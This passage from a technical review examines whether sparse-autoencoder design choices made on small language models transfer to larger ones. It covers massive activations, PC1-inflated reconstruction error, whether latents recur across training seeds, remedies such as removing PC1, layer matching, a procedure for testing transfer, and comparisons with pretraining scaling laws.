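In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared SAE designs on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B with a concept-based test, and the designs ranked similarly on both models. They generated about 380,000 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and could make two concepts occur together more often, for example by including more positive sentences about science.

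For each concept, they found the latent whose activity correlated with it most strongly and set that latent to five times its maximum value. A probe on the subject model's last layer then measured how much every concept had changed. Their selectivity score divides the change in the intended concept by the total change in the others, so a latent that affects only its own concept has a very high score. The averages for three designs were as follows, including SSAE, which trains on differences between the activations of paired sentences:

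| | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.1 | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

TopK was the most selective in every column. It also led in three of four comparisons on a related score, which measures how exclusively a concept responds to its own latent. SSAE led in the fourth, on Gemma. Choosing TopK based on Pythia-70M would therefore have worked well for Gemma on these tests. However, most of TopK's scores were below 1, meaning its latents changed other concepts more in total than the intended one.

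The concepts tested may explain why this ranking carried over when many of SAEBench's did not. Tense and voice are basic properties of a sentence, and Mueller and colleagues first checked that simple probes could detect each concept accurately in the subject models' activations. The three designs also differ more from one another than BatchTopK and Matryoshka do, which makes their order easier to reproduce.

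Other conclusions from Pythia would still have been wrong for Gemma. Making two concepts more correlated in the training data lowered TopK's selectivity on Pythia, from 0.84 to 0.53, but raised it on Gemma, from 0.45 to 0.67. In a separate test on Pythia-70M, single latents in SSAEs matched the concepts more closely than those in publicly available SAEs trained on ordinary text, but this was not true on Gemma-2-2B.

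## When the small model's activations are unlike the target's

A small model can differ from its target in ways that have little to do with size. One important difference is the share of activation variance that comes from a few tokens with very large activation vectors. This share affects how to interpret reconstruction error, which latents look important, and which architecture seems most reliable.

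### Massive activations and attention sinks

In many language models, a few entries in the first token's activation vector, called massive activations, grow to hundreds or thousands of times the usual size. They usually occur with attention sinks, which *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as tokens of little semantic importance that get a disproportionate share of later tokens' attention.

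Attention weights must add up to 1, even when no earlier token is useful. If most of the weight goes to a token that contributes almost nothing, called an attention sink, the attention block leaves the residual stream nearly unchanged. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested the connection between attention sinks and the first token's unusually long vector. They removed what the first layer's MLP adds to that token in Llama-3-8B. Its vector was then at most twice as long as the others, instead of about a hundred times as long, and the attention sinks disappeared.

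These huge vectors point in nearly the same direction. If 1% of tokens have activations 50 times as long as the rest, they contribute 0.01 × 2,500 = 25 units of squared length, compared with 0.99 for all the other tokens together. About 96% of the variance then lies along their shared direction, making it approximately the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most.

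### How PC1 hides reconstruction error

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied how massive activations affect SAEs in ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B. They trained TopK SAEs with four latents per dimension and k = 64 on the middle layer of each model, usually with five seeds. They used 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, in passages of up to 128 tokens.

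Let w be PC1's share of the variance. Write E₁ for the error along PC1 as a fraction of the variance along it, and E_rest for the same ratio over all other directions. Squared errors in perpendicular directions add up, so the reported error is

$$E_{\text{total}} = w\,E_1 + (1-w)\,E_{\text{rest}}$$

The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, and the first term made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping it gives

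$$\frac{E_{\text{rest}}}{E_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w}$$

For GPT-2, w was 0.970 on the training text, so the error on everything else is about 1/0.030, or 33 times the reported error. The factor is about 4.6 for Gemma-2-2B (w = 0.781) and 3.3 for Gemma-2-9B (w = 0.700). On separate test text, where w was slightly lower, Delisle and Tan measured these errors:

| Subject model | w | Reported error | Error outside PC1 | Ratio |
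|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82% | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 5.5 |
| GPT-2 small | 97% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 32 |
| Pythia-160M | 93% | 0.0103 | 0.149 | 14 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 4.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 96% | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 22 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 892 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 31 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

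Qwen has the lowest reported error but the highest error outside PC1, so comparing explained variance between a small model and its target can be badly misleading. Fixed thresholds for explained variance are also a problem. Gadgil and colleagues looked for SAEs that explained about 90% of the variance, but on these GPT-2 activations, an SAE that reconstructed only PC1 would explain 97%.

Comparing designs on the same model is safer. As long as every design reconstructs the first principal component (PC1) well, the same factor multiplies all their errors, so their ranking and the regret as a fraction of the lowest error stay the same.

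The share w varies more with model family than with size. GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B have almost the same value, though Llama has about 64 times as many parameters. Both Gemma models are low, and the three larger Pythia models are all between 93% and 96%. Pythia-70M differs from the rest of its family, so it may be a poor stand-in for larger Pythia models.

The value of w also depends on passage length. At one layer of Pythia-160M, it was 88% with 128-token passages but 33% with 2,049-token passages, presumably because first tokens were much rarer in the longer ones. A fair comparison between two models requires the same passage length for both.

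### Which latents recur from one seed to the next

An SAE can reconstruct PC1 with a single latent that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and cancel out in other directions. If two latents are each at an angle θ to PC1, on opposite sides of it, each needs the value a/(2 cos θ) to reconstruct a vector of length *a* along PC1. TopK doesn't penalise the size of these values, so this solution is as good as a single aligned latent, and SAEs trained with different seeds find different combinations. An L1 penalty favours the aligned latent, because its value is *a*, while the values of the two tilted latents add up to a/cos θ, which is larger.

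Tilted latents can also look very important. At θ = 80°, removing one of the two latents causes a squared error of 8.3a², compared with a² for removing both, because nothing cancels the remaining latent's sideways component. Researchers often rank latents by how much the subject model's loss rises when they set each one to zero, and this ranking puts tilted latents near the top.

Delisle and Tan counted a latent as recurring if an SAE trained with another seed had a latent with a similar output direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents did not recur, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports, more generally, that individual latents often do not recur, but the space they span mostly does.

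Delisle and Tan then compared five architectures on eight models, aiming for an L0 of about 64. They recalibrated JumpReLU's thresholds periodically instead of learning them. The table shows the percentage of the 50 most important latents that recurred.

| Subject model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11 | 100 |
| Pythia-160M | 9 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 87 | 96.5 |
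| Pythia-1.4B | 10 | 14 | 12 | 86 | 98.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76 | 79 | 97 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 10 | 18 | 26 | 15 | 97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6 | 33 | 32 | 47 | 97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 62 | 61 | 99 | 97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90 | 90 | 75 | 63 | 95 |

Someone choosing by this score alone on Pythia-160M would have picked ReLU with L1. ReLU scores at least 95% on every model, so that choice carries over well. Gated's two-point lead over ReLU on Llama is too small to matter, because repeating the TopK runs on Gemma-2-9B changed TopK's score from 90% to 84%.

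But ReLU usually reconstructs poorly, so the researcher might well have preferred Gated, which scored 87%. Gated would have been an excellent choice for Llama-3.1-8B, where it scored 99%. But on Pythia-6.9B, a larger model from the same family as the small one, it scored 15%, a regret of 82 percentage points. The researcher would also have rejected TopK as unreliable, although it beat Gated by 27 points on Gemma-2-9B.

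The Pythia-6.9B result depends heavily on tuning. Raising Gated's sparsity penalty from 7 to 8 increased the score from 15% to 77%, while L0 fell from about 70 to 58 and the error outside PC1 rose only from 0.319 to 0.325. The 15% score therefore doesn't show that Gated fails on large models. Size also can't explain why Gated scored 11% on GPT-2 and 87% on Pythia-160M, since both small models have 12 layers and 768 dimensions.

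Gated may be so inconsistent because its penalty doesn't apply directly to the latents' values. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the values, Gated's score on GPT-2 rose from 11% to 98%.

For TopK on GPT-2, leaving the first token out of the importance ranking raised the score from 5.5% to 70% without any retraining. The low score came mostly from latents that looked important because of their behavior on first tokens, so a low score doesn't mean the whole SAE is unreliable.

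### Removing PC1 before training

Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to subtract each activation's component along PC1, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the reconstruction. The subject model still gets the signal it needs for attention sinks, but the SAE no longer has to represent it.

With PC1 removed, Gated scored between 80% and 99% on all eight models, and TopK between 80% and 98%. On Pythia-6.9B, Gated rose from 15% to 92%. Removing PC1 therefore makes the choice of architecture matter much less for this score, and makes results on Pythia-160M a better guide to the larger models.

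It would have been easy to underestimate on a small model how much removing PC1 improves reconstruction. Removing it reduced the error outside PC1 by 1.4% on Pythia-160M and 2.2% on GPT-2, but by 34% on Qwen-2.5-7B. On tokens with massive activations, the standard Qwen SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with PC1. Removing PC1 requires storing one more number per token, but nearly all of the gain on Qwen remained when Delisle and Tan reduced k to 63 to compensate.

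If an SAE is already trained, a researcher can leave latents partly aligned with PC1 out of the importance ranking. Delisle and Tan excluded those with a squared cosine of at least 0.01, which was less than 4% of live latents on each model. Between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 latents recurred. Excluding these latents changes which ones a researcher studies, but not the SAE or its reconstruction.

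Another option is to add a small L1 penalty to TopK, but the best coefficient doesn't transfer between models. A coefficient of 0.1 raised the score to 94% on Pythia-1.4B but only to about 50% on GPT-2, where 0.3 was necessary to reach 95%. In another set of GPT-2 runs, which also used gradient clipping, a coefficient of 0.3 left only 53 live latents.

### Dropping the first token

Leaving first tokens out of the training data is simpler, but whether it removes the problem depends on where a model's massive activations occur. Delisle and Tan recalculated PC1's share of the variance with different tokens excluded:

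| Subject model | All tokens | Without the first token | Without the first or any special token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 97% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 3% | 3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92% | 88% | 88% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77% | 67% | 15% |

Dropping the first token works on GPT-2 and Llama but hardly changes anything on Pythia or Qwen, where other tokens also have massive activations. A successful test on GPT-2 therefore carries over to Llama-3.1-8B but not to Qwen. Even on Llama, dropping the first token works only if each passage begins with the usual start-of-text marker. Without the marker, PC1's share was still 91% after the token was dropped.

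A related approach is to exclude all very long vectors from training. On GPT-2, this slightly reduced the error on the remaining tokens. But the SAE was not trained on the long vectors and reconstructed them so badly that using its output for every token raised the subject model's loss to 5.32, compared with 4.11 for a standard SAE. Anyone who trains this way should leave those tokens' activations unchanged when inserting the SAE into the model.

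### Normalising the inputs

Another remedy is to scale every activation vector to length one, as Gao and colleagues did. They found that first tokens in GPT-2 small had vectors more than ten times as long as those at other positions, except at the earliest layers and the last. If the first token's vector in one of their 64-token passages is ten times as long as each of the others, it accounts for 100/(100 + 63), or 61%, of the passage's total squared length. Scaling reduces that share to 1/64, or 1.6%.

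Normalising the activations makes the reported error much more informative. Delisle and Tan evaluated one of the published GPT-2 SAEs with and without normalisation. The error outside PC1 was 10.9 times the total error in the original units, but only 1.03 times with normalised activations.

Normalisation doesn't always produce a better SAE. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on normalised inputs and converted the reconstructions back to the original units. The error outside PC1 barely changed on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, but on Qwen-2.5-7B it rose from 0.32 to 0.47. Testing on any of the three smaller models would not have revealed this increase.

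Templeton and colleagues multiplied every input by the same scale factor. This leaves w unchanged because it stretches all directions equally, but it can make a copied λ unsuitable. In the earlier example, where 1% of tokens are 50 times as long as the rest, the average squared length is about 26 times that of an ordinary token. Rescaling to a standard average squared length therefore makes ordinary tokens about a fifth as long as they would be on a model without massive activations. For those tokens, the same λ gives the L1 penalty about five times as much weight relative to the error.

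In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) changed the SAE encoder to score each latent by the cosine similarity between its encoder direction and the activation, multiplied by a learned power of the activation's length. On Qwen3-8B, this raised one-latent probing accuracy from 0.667 to 0.813 with the same explained variance. It also helped on Gemma-2-2B, but the advantage did not hold at deep layers of models that use LayerNorm, an older normalisation method. GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, so a test on one of their later layers could lead a researcher to reject a change that would help on Qwen.

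### Choosing comparable layers

Layers within one model can differ as much as models do. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) shows that massive activations appear abruptly in a single layer. They usually shrink again near the end of the model. In Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that PC1's share rose from 10% after the first layer to 93% after the fourth, then fell to 45% after the eleventh.

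Conclusions about an SAE design can depend on which layer is tested. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-1.4B, 8% of the top latents recurred at a middle layer, where w was 93%, and 96% recurred at the last layer, where w was 11%. Someone who tested only the last layer would see no reproducibility problem and no benefit from removing PC1.

Other settings also vary with depth. In Gao and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 small, the best learning rate varied by less than a factor of two across layers and sites, so a short sweep would cover the range. Earlier layers needed noticeably more tokens to converge. Latents from earlier layers were easier to describe as token patterns, while those from later layers were better at detecting known concepts. SAEs on the last layer seemed worse in early experiments, so Gao and colleagues used layer 8 of 12.

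The usual way to match layers between models is by relative depth. If the small model has L_S layers and the target has L_T, layer ℓ_S corresponds to

$$\ell_T \approx \ell_S \cdot \frac{L_T}{L_S}$$

so layer 6 of 12 corresponds to layer 16 of 32. Karvonen and colleagues' comparison did not match depth in this way. They used a layer about 70% of the way through Pythia-160M and one about halfway through Gemma-2-2B, which may account for some of the differences in their concept-based rankings.

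Relative depth is least reliable for matching layers between models near the layer where massive activations begin. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that they first appear in the output of layer 2 in the 32-layer LLaMA2-7B. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that they always begin at layer 5 in the 24-layer Pythia-410M. LLaMA2-7B therefore already has massive activations a tenth of the way through, while Pythia-410M does not.

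A researcher can check for this before training any SAEs by calculating w at every layer of both models, using the same passage length and excluding the same kinds of tokens. Delisle and Tan estimated PC1 from 50,000 activations, so this takes very little compute. Among the small model's layers at about the right relative depth, the best choice is the one whose w is closest to the target's. Depth matters too because an early layer and a late one can have similar w (59% after the third layer of Pythia-160M and 64% after the twelfth) while representing very different things. If no layer at a suitable depth comes close, removing PC1 from both models' activations makes the comparison fairer.

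## How to test whether a choice will carry over

A researcher can first compare the options on several small models of different sizes, then briefly test the best few on the target model. If the best option changes between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, there is little reason to trust the small-model result at 7 billion. No published SAE study seems to have followed the whole procedure below, but there is evidence for most of the steps, much of it from language-model pretraining.

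### Choosing the subject models

The test should use at least three small models, preferably from the target's own family. For Pythia-6.9B, which has 4,096 dimensions, a good set is Pythia-70M, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, which have 512, 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions. The activations should come from the same relative depth in each model, and the text, passage length, treatment of first tokens and normalisation should stay the same. A difference in any of these could change the ranking and be mistaken for an effect of model size.

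The spacing of the sizes matters when fitting a rule. Suppose we plot the base-2 logarithm of the best learning rate against x, the base-2 logarithm of the dimension, and fit a straight line through m models. If each point has an error of σ, the standard error of the line at the target's position x* is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{m} + \frac{(x^* - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}}$$

For the three models above, this is 1.5σ. For Pythia-70M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, which are closer together and further from the target, it is 3.5σ. If each sweep finds the best rate to within about half a doubling, the prediction for the target is typically off by a factor of 1.7 with the first set and 3.4 with the second. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the same effect in forecasts of pretraining loss, where estimating an error floor adds further uncertainty.

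Before training any SAEs, compare the share of activation variance explained by the first principal component (PC1) across the models, and use ordinary probes to check that each model represents the concepts in the planned tests. If the shares differ a lot, remove PC1 from every model's activations. Drop any concept or model that fails the probe check. If few concepts are left or no layers are comparable, it is better to stop here and tune on the target model's own activations.

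### Running the options

The test should compare three to five options that are far enough apart to give different results, such as k values of 32, 64 and 128 instead of 60, 64 and 68. Each option needs training runs with at least three seeds on every model.

Each design being compared needs its own learning rate. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained GPT-2 small on two versions of a web dataset. The original version gave the better model at one learning rate, but the version with stricter removal of duplicates did at a slightly higher rate. A comparison of TopK and JumpReLU at a single learning rate could likewise favor the wrong design.

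Wang and colleagues also propose a shortcut: training every small model at a very low learning rate, around 0.00001 or less. Across 23 training datasets, the rank correlation between small models and separately tuned larger ones rose from below 0.75 at standard rates to above 0.92 at low ones. But their argument for why this works is about comparing datasets, and nobody seems to have tried it for comparing SAE designs. The latents of an SAE trained this slowly also might not have settled yet.

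Poor tuning on small models can make a choice look as if it doesn't carry over. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws to language models with 4 to 34 million parameters. It could not fit a reliable law from 4 or 16 random combinations of settings at each size. The law was visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Good settings were also rarer on small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

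It is unclear whether SAEs are also harder to tune on small subject models. An SAE sweep usually covers fewer settings, so it shouldn't need hundreds of runs. But if an option does best at the edge of the range tested, that range is too narrow for a fair comparison.

If the options differ by less than the noise on every model, there is no ranking to transfer. The researcher can then choose the option that takes the least compute to train, or find a more sensitive score.

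### Fitting a rule or comparing rankings

For a numerical setting, a researcher can fit the scaling rule to all but the largest of the small models, then check how well it predicts the best value for that model. Fitting a straight line takes two points, so three model sizes leave one for the test. A curve with a floor has three unknowns and can usually fit three points exactly, so testing it takes at least four sizes. If using the predicted value lowers quality on the held-out model by more than the researcher would accept on the target, the rule has failed and the target needs its own sweep.

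The held-out model must not influence the fit, even indirectly. When Zaher and colleagues used the geometry of one model's layers to predict another model's scaling exponents, they standardised both sets of measurements with the first model's averages and standard deviations. Using the second model's own averages would have leaked information about the exponents they were trying to predict.

For options that aren't numbers, compare the rankings on each pair of models. Kendall's tau is a common measure. If C pairs of options are in the same order on both models and D pairs are in opposite orders, then

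$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

The gaps between scores matter as well as the order. If one design outscores another by 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 on three successively larger models, tau is 1 for every pair of models, but the second design will probably score higher on the target model. A change in the order, or a lead that shrinks steadily, is a reason not to rely on the small models' ranking.

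### Confirming the best few on the target

Results from small models can't show on their own whether a design choice will carry over to larger ones. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) makes this point about pretraining, where researchers have to run larger experiments to verify that results hold across scale.

One way to test an SAE choice is to compare the two or three options that did best on the small models, using short training runs on stored activations from the target model. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Gemma Scope* that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than regenerating them once.

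Testing several of the small model's best options on the target model protects against small errors in the ranking. Wang and colleagues measured top-k regret, the quality lost by testing only the small model's k best options on the target and keeping the winner. With standard learning rates and a small k, the regret could exceed 0.25 in validation loss, which is large for a language model.

Short runs favour designs that learn quickly, so a fair test compares the finalists at two points, such as 50 and 100 million tokens. If their ranking changes between the two, the runs should be longer. If the design that won on the small models clearly loses on the target model, or works there only with settings far from those the rule predicted, it is better to discard the small-model result and tune on the target.

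### A worked example

The scores in this example are invented. A researcher tests four SAE designs with one-latent sparse probing, evaluating each SAE once. The researcher later runs all four on the target to see whether the choice was right.

| Design | Small model | Target |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.79 |

D ranks first on the small model, and C ranks first on the target. Four of the six pairs keep their order (A and B, A and C, A and D, B and C), but D drops below both B and C, so Kendall's tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. The regret from choosing D is 0.81 − 0.79 = 0.02.

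The regret is below 0.035, the smallest difference that Chanin found to be reliable for single evaluations with this score on Gemma-2-2B. C and D could therefore be equally good on the target, and the data can't show that the small-model results led to the wrong choice. If the same threshold applies to both models, the only reliable differences are that D beats A on the small model and that B and C beat A on the target. The results from the two models are consistent, and both support dropping A.

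A tau of 0.33 is also weak evidence that the ranking transferred. With four designs, a random order would give a tau at least that high 37.5% of the time. Even a perfect match would occur by chance about once in 24 tries.

Averaging five evaluations of each SAE would lower the threshold to about 0.016, but scores would still vary between training runs. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.03, roughly what Korznikov and colleagues saw with this score, detecting a true gap of 0.02 with 80% probability would take about 35 training runs of each design. It makes more sense to switch to a steadier score or accept that C and D are too close to separate.

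Someone following the last step of the procedure would have tested the small model's top two designs, D and C, on the target. Picking either one would have led to a measured regret of at most 0.02.

### What the makers of large SAE suites did

*Gemma Scope 2* is probably the largest published test of reusing settings across model sizes, although McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) did not design it as a test. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters, using the same learning rate (0.00007), batch size (4,096) and bandwidth (0.001) for every run. Bandwidth controls the approximate gradient that trains JumpReLU's thresholds.

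They also used the same widths and target L0s for every model. On every layer, they trained SAEs with about 16,000 and 256,000 latents and target L0s of 10 and 100. They trained more combinations of width and L0 at four layers, located at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of each model's depth. They also divided each site's activations by a constant so that their average squared length was one, which they say makes settings transfer more reliably between layers and sites.

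The learning rate and bandwidth came from the first Gemma Scope, on Gemma 2. Lieberum and colleagues had chosen the bandwidth with sweeps across several layers and sites. They used one learning rate for SAEs with 16,000 to a million latents, although the 1/√n rule would lower the rate by a factor of eight over that range. They increased the training tokens fourfold, from 4 billion for the narrowest SAEs to 16 billion for the widest, whereas Gao and colleagues' exponent for GPT-2 small implies a twelvefold increase.

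*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, has TopK SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with a k of 50 or 100. It sets width differently, giving every SAE on an ordinary (dense) model 16 latents per dimension. The table compares the smallest and largest dense models in the two suites, using the narrowest SAE for each.

| | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
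| Dimensions | 640 | 5,376 | 2,048 | 5,120 |
| Latents | 16,384 | 16,384 | 32,768 | 81,920 |
| Latents per dimension | 26 | 3 | 16 | 16 |
| L0 of 100 as a share of the dimensions | 16% | 1.9% | 4.9% | 2.0% |

McDougall and colleagues copied the width, while the Qwen Team copied the ratio of width to dimension. Neither team scaled L0 with the dimension. The Qwen Team also trained wider SAEs, with up to 64 latents per dimension, on two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. Both have 2,048 dimensions, like Qwen3-1.7B, so the team evidently didn't think dimension alone should determine width.

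The Qwen Team also filtered out activations with extremely large norms to keep training stable. These activations were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially on first tokens. One model is almost five times the size of the other, but both belong to the same generation, which is more evidence that massive activations depend on the model family.

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) covers only Llama-3.1-8B, so it can't show whether settings transfer between model sizes. He, Shu and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 8 and 32 latents per dimension on every layer, all at a learning rate of 0.0008. That is eleven times the rate Lieberum and colleagues used on Gemma-2-9B, a model of nearly the same size. The two recipes differ in SAE type, normalisation and learning-rate schedule, any of which could affect the best learning rate more than the subject model's size does.

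These suites show that one set of settings can produce usable SAEs on models that differ a hundredfold in parameters, but not how much better the SAEs could have been with other settings. Measuring that would require training SAEs on both the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models at two or three other learning rates, which would take little compute if done at a single layer.

### How well small runs predict pretraining

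Developers of language models have tested small-scale predictions much more thoroughly. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 text datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They then checked how often a small model's results correctly predicted which of two datasets would give the 1-billion-parameter model higher average accuracy on ten question-answering tests.

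The ranking at 150 million parameters put about 80% of pairs in the right order (a Kendall's tau of about 0.6), so around 60 of the 300 pairs among the 25 datasets were wrong. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws across several sizes, and none led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one size. An SAE researcher might therefore learn more from a careful comparison on one moderately small model than from fitting a curve to results from several tiny ones, but would still need at least one other size to see whether the ranking changes.

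The 80% figure may not apply to models tuned separately for each dataset. Magnusson and colleagues instead set the learning rate by a formula based on model size, and Wang and colleagues argue that conclusions from such a comparison may depend on those settings.

Small models predicted some tests much better than others, and they did well when scores varied little between seeds or differed widely between datasets. On two coding benchmarks, small models solved too few problems for their accuracy to be informative, but comparing the probabilities they gave to the correct answers identified the better dataset about 80% of the time. This did not work for two mathematics benchmarks. For SAEs, the coding result suggests looking for continuous scores that change before a latent becomes good enough to pass a yes-or-no test.

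Predictions of loss can extend much further. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and reports that it held for models with 60 to 600 million. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) used a scaling law to predict the losses of five models trained with up to 113 times as much compute as any in the fit. The largest error was 0.66%, but an error of that size could still reverse the predicted order of two designs whose losses differ by 0.5%.

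The form of a scaling law matters most when training data is very scarce or very plentiful for a model's size. *Skaling* (2026) shows that the standard formula, which adds separate terms for model size and training data, is biased in both cases. Letting size and data interact cut the average error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Gao and colleagues' scaling law for SAEs already includes such an interaction, between width and k.

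In Lourie and colleagues' main example, the extrapolation depends on an assumption about the floor. They compared putting a transformer's normalisation layers before each block (pre-norm) with putting them after it (post-norm), at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. Pre-norm was better over the range they tested. When they fitted a separate floor for each design, the curves predicted that post-norm would eventually win, but with a shared floor pre-norm stayed ahead. They chose pre-norm, partly because post-norm was harder to tune at every size. For SAEs too, a comparison close to the tested sizes is safer to trust than the point where two fitted curves cross.

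Small models can also reveal some failures that usually appear only in large ones. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reproduced two known instabilities by training small models at high learning rates, and the remedies that researchers use on large models worked on the small ones too. An SAE researcher could similarly raise the learning rate on the small model until training diverges, with and without gradient clipping. If clipping clearly extends the range of usable learning rates, it belongs in the large run even if it made no difference at the small model's best rate.

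### Where the comparison with pretraining fails

Pretraining researchers mostly agree that loss is the quantity to predict. Language models trained on the same text to equal loss tend to have similar abilities, so the design that reaches a given loss with less compute is usually better. Lourie and colleagues confirmed this for pre-norm and post-norm models on several tests.

SAEs have no measure of quality equivalent to pretraining loss. McDougall and colleagues write that there is "no consensus" on a reliable metric for the quality of an SAE or its latents. Reconstruction error comes closest, but it misses faults such as absorption.

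The available scores also give the least consistent rankings when a researcher has to choose between similar SAEs. Chanin compared how different scores ranked the same SAEs. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.44 for four SAEs that differed in architecture and sparsity, but only 0.08 for four similar Matryoshka SAEs. Among the similar SAEs, a researcher who used a different score would often have chosen a different SAE.

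The training data is another difference. Lourie and colleagues limit their method to experiments that keep the data fixed, because the relationship between loss and ability no longer holds when the data changes. An SAE's training data changes whenever the subject model does.

Interpretability scores can in principle be predicted from small models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a language model with a layer of labelled concepts that it learns during pretraining. From small versions, they predicted the 8-billion-parameter version's loss to within 0.11 nats (a unit of prediction loss) and three of four interpretability scores within tight bounds. But they had defined the concepts in advance and trained every model to use them, whereas an SAE must find its latents without labels. An SAE researcher can come closest to this setup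 by choosing, before looking at any results, one score that reflects the intended use, such as probe accuracy on a particular set of concepts, and using it on every model.
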